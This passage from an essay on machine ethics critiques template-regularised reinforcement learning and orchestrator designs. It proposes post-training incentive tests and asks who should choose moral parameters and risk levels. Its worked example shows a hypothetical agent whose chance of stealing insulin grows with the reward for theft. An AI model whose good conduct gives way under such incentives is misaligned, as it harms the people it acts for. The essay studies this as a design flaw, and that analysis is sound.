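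- **An orchestrator.** A filter first removes actions that break strict rules. A second component then decides whether the situation calls for a virtuous policy or a utilitarian one.

The template method comes from earlier work and is the most precise of these. The machine maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the mean squared difference between the machine's action probabilities and those of the template, and $\lambda$ sets how much the template matters. In tests on a simple role-playing game, raising $\lambda$ made the agent choose the honest action more often.

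This probably does not produce a stable character. Suppose Hal's template is never to steal, and his only choice comes at the start, when he steals with probability $q$ and otherwise waits throughout. His expected reward is $-8.4 + 3.4q$ and $L$ is $q^2$, so the best choice is $q = 1.7/\lambda$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\lambda = 17$, he steals 10% of the time. If all the rewards double, he steals 20% of the time. An honest person might also give way under enough pressure, but Hal's probability of stealing rises in proportion to what he can gain by it, up to the maximum, which is nearly the opposite of what Ghasemi and Crowley mean by a virtue.

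The orchestrator has a similar weakness, because most of the moral judgement goes into deciding when to be virtuous and when to be utilitarian. Ghasemi and Crowley hope that a machine can learn this from social interaction, but they haven't tested it. They also admit that all their methods may eventually reduce to a single reward, and that this may be a limitation of standard reinforcement learning.

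Their proposed tests are more immediately useful. The tests change the incentives or replace the other agents after training, then measure whether good behaviour persists. Developers can run these tests on any learned policy, whatever moral theory it represents. For example, a designer could train a machine in Hal's position with a penalty for theft, then double the value of the insulin and count the thefts.

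### Who chooses the numbers

All these models depend on choices that somebody makes before the machine acts, including the moral theory, the value of a death, the tolerance and the list of people who count. Developers usually make these choices, although they have no special authority to decide how much risk Carla should bear.

In their ethics statement, Svegliato and colleagues accept that their method doesn't replace this deliberation. They want developers to document what a moral test omits and to continually seek feedback from a range of people who deal with the machine in varied situations. They also warn against choosing an ethical framework because it is easy to implement. This advice is good but difficult to follow. The three principles they tested all fit a linear program, and they left utilitarianism and Kantianism, which may need harder methods, to future work.

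Documentation is most useful if it explains what would change the machine's behaviour. For the insulin case, it could list that every death counts equally, that theft has no penalty, and that a penalty above 3.4 would make the machine wait. It should also include the 0.25 chance that Carla dies under the chosen policy. Someone who has never heard of an MDP could object to any of these points, but somebody would still need the power to act on the objection.

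Participation raises the question of whose views should prevail. Suppose Hal's 25 neighbours vote on the two options from the beginning of this section. If each votes to minimise their own risk, they will vote 24 to one for him to take everything from Carla. If they instead vote before a lottery picks the one person he would take everything from, each faces a 0.01 risk under either option, so nobody has a selfish reason to prefer one. The voting procedure can therefore matter as much as the number of people consulted.

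Dargasz discusses the same problem in choosing a moral judge. Voting and public deliberation are possible methods, but relying on public opinion might leave the machine's morality with no basis except popularity. Dargasz suggests including ethicists among the judges and starting the robot with some reasons that many moral theories support. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, recommends combining ethical theory with standards that experts in the relevant profession accept, which most of the projects it reviewed hadn't done. Both suggestions would probably catch careless mistakes. But nurses and ethicists also disagree among themselves, and their expertise doesn't entitle them to accept risks on Carla's behalf.

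In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) argues more broadly that machine ethics can't guarantee ethical behaviour, and that even a complete technical solution wouldn't ensure good results for society. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* points out that a machine built for one domain is less likely to lack the knowledge or computing power it needs. That helps with the first claim but hardly affects the second. A delivery drone might follow every rule in its model while its owner uses it to spy on the neighbours, because the owner's decision to buy and use it is not one of the drone's actions.

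Who sets the acceptable level of risk could reasonably depend on who bears it. A robot's owner can choose how much risk to accept for themselves, as patients do when they consent to treatment. Risks to strangers are a matter for public authorities, which already set safety standards for cars and medicines and are accountable for them.
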